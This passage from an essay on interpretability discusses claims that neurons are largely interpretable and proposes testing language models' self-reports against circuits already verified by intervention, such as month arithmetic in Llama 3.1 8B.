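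Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model, seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata attributes this difficulty to weak tools and flaws in the model's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that concise descriptions of neurons in language models help predict when those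 neurons will be active.

If this is right, reverse-engineering will take much less work. But a list of neurons with accurate descriptions could still leave out how the neurons work together, as groups of them do when Llama 3.1 8B does addition.

There may also be a limit in principle. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up to the work on latent knowledge, raises the possibility that training can produce kinds of understanding that human science could not reach with similar computing resources. Modular addition doesn't test this possibility, because the model's algorithm uses trigonometry taught in school.

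### Known circuits as a test of self-reports

The circuits that researchers have already recovered could still be useful for judging methods that take less work. A method meant to reveal how a model works should first succeed where the answer is known. Researchers could ask a model about a computation they have confirmed by intervention, then check its report against the circuit.

The work on months suggests a good first test. When Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?", it computes 14, then converts it to February. Researchers could copy in activations from a sum that equals 2. The model should still answer "February", because 2 also stands for February. Researchers would then ask the model which number it reached before naming the month. It would say 2 if its report drew on the altered computation, but 14 if it reasoned from the question, or from the answer and the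 published research.

Following Eftekharizadeh, the researchers should repeat the test with edits of the same size that carry no particular number. They should also give the conversation to another model and see how well it guesses. They should leave out disputed details, such as whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza, because a wrong answer key would penalise accurate reports. They could use the same items to test the Jacobian lens and activation verbalizers, which ought to show 2 instead of 14 after the change.

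Nobody appears to have published a test set of this kind, though several studies are similar. Li and colleagues scored models on predicting the results of interpretability experiments, but the experiments concerned individual features and activations. Atkinson and colleagues tested whether reports and choices share a cause in 32 pairs of fine-tuned models, and Eftekharizadeh used a planted cause. None started from a complete circuit. Barez and colleagues list models that interpret themselves as one of six current directions in interpretability research, which makes an independent check more valuable.

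A method that scores well on the test might still be unreliable elsewhere, because the test would include only circuits that researchers managed to find, and these are probably tidier than most of what a language model does. A poor score would be more informative, because if a method can't recover the number 2 from a known calculation, there is little reason to trust it on an unknown one.
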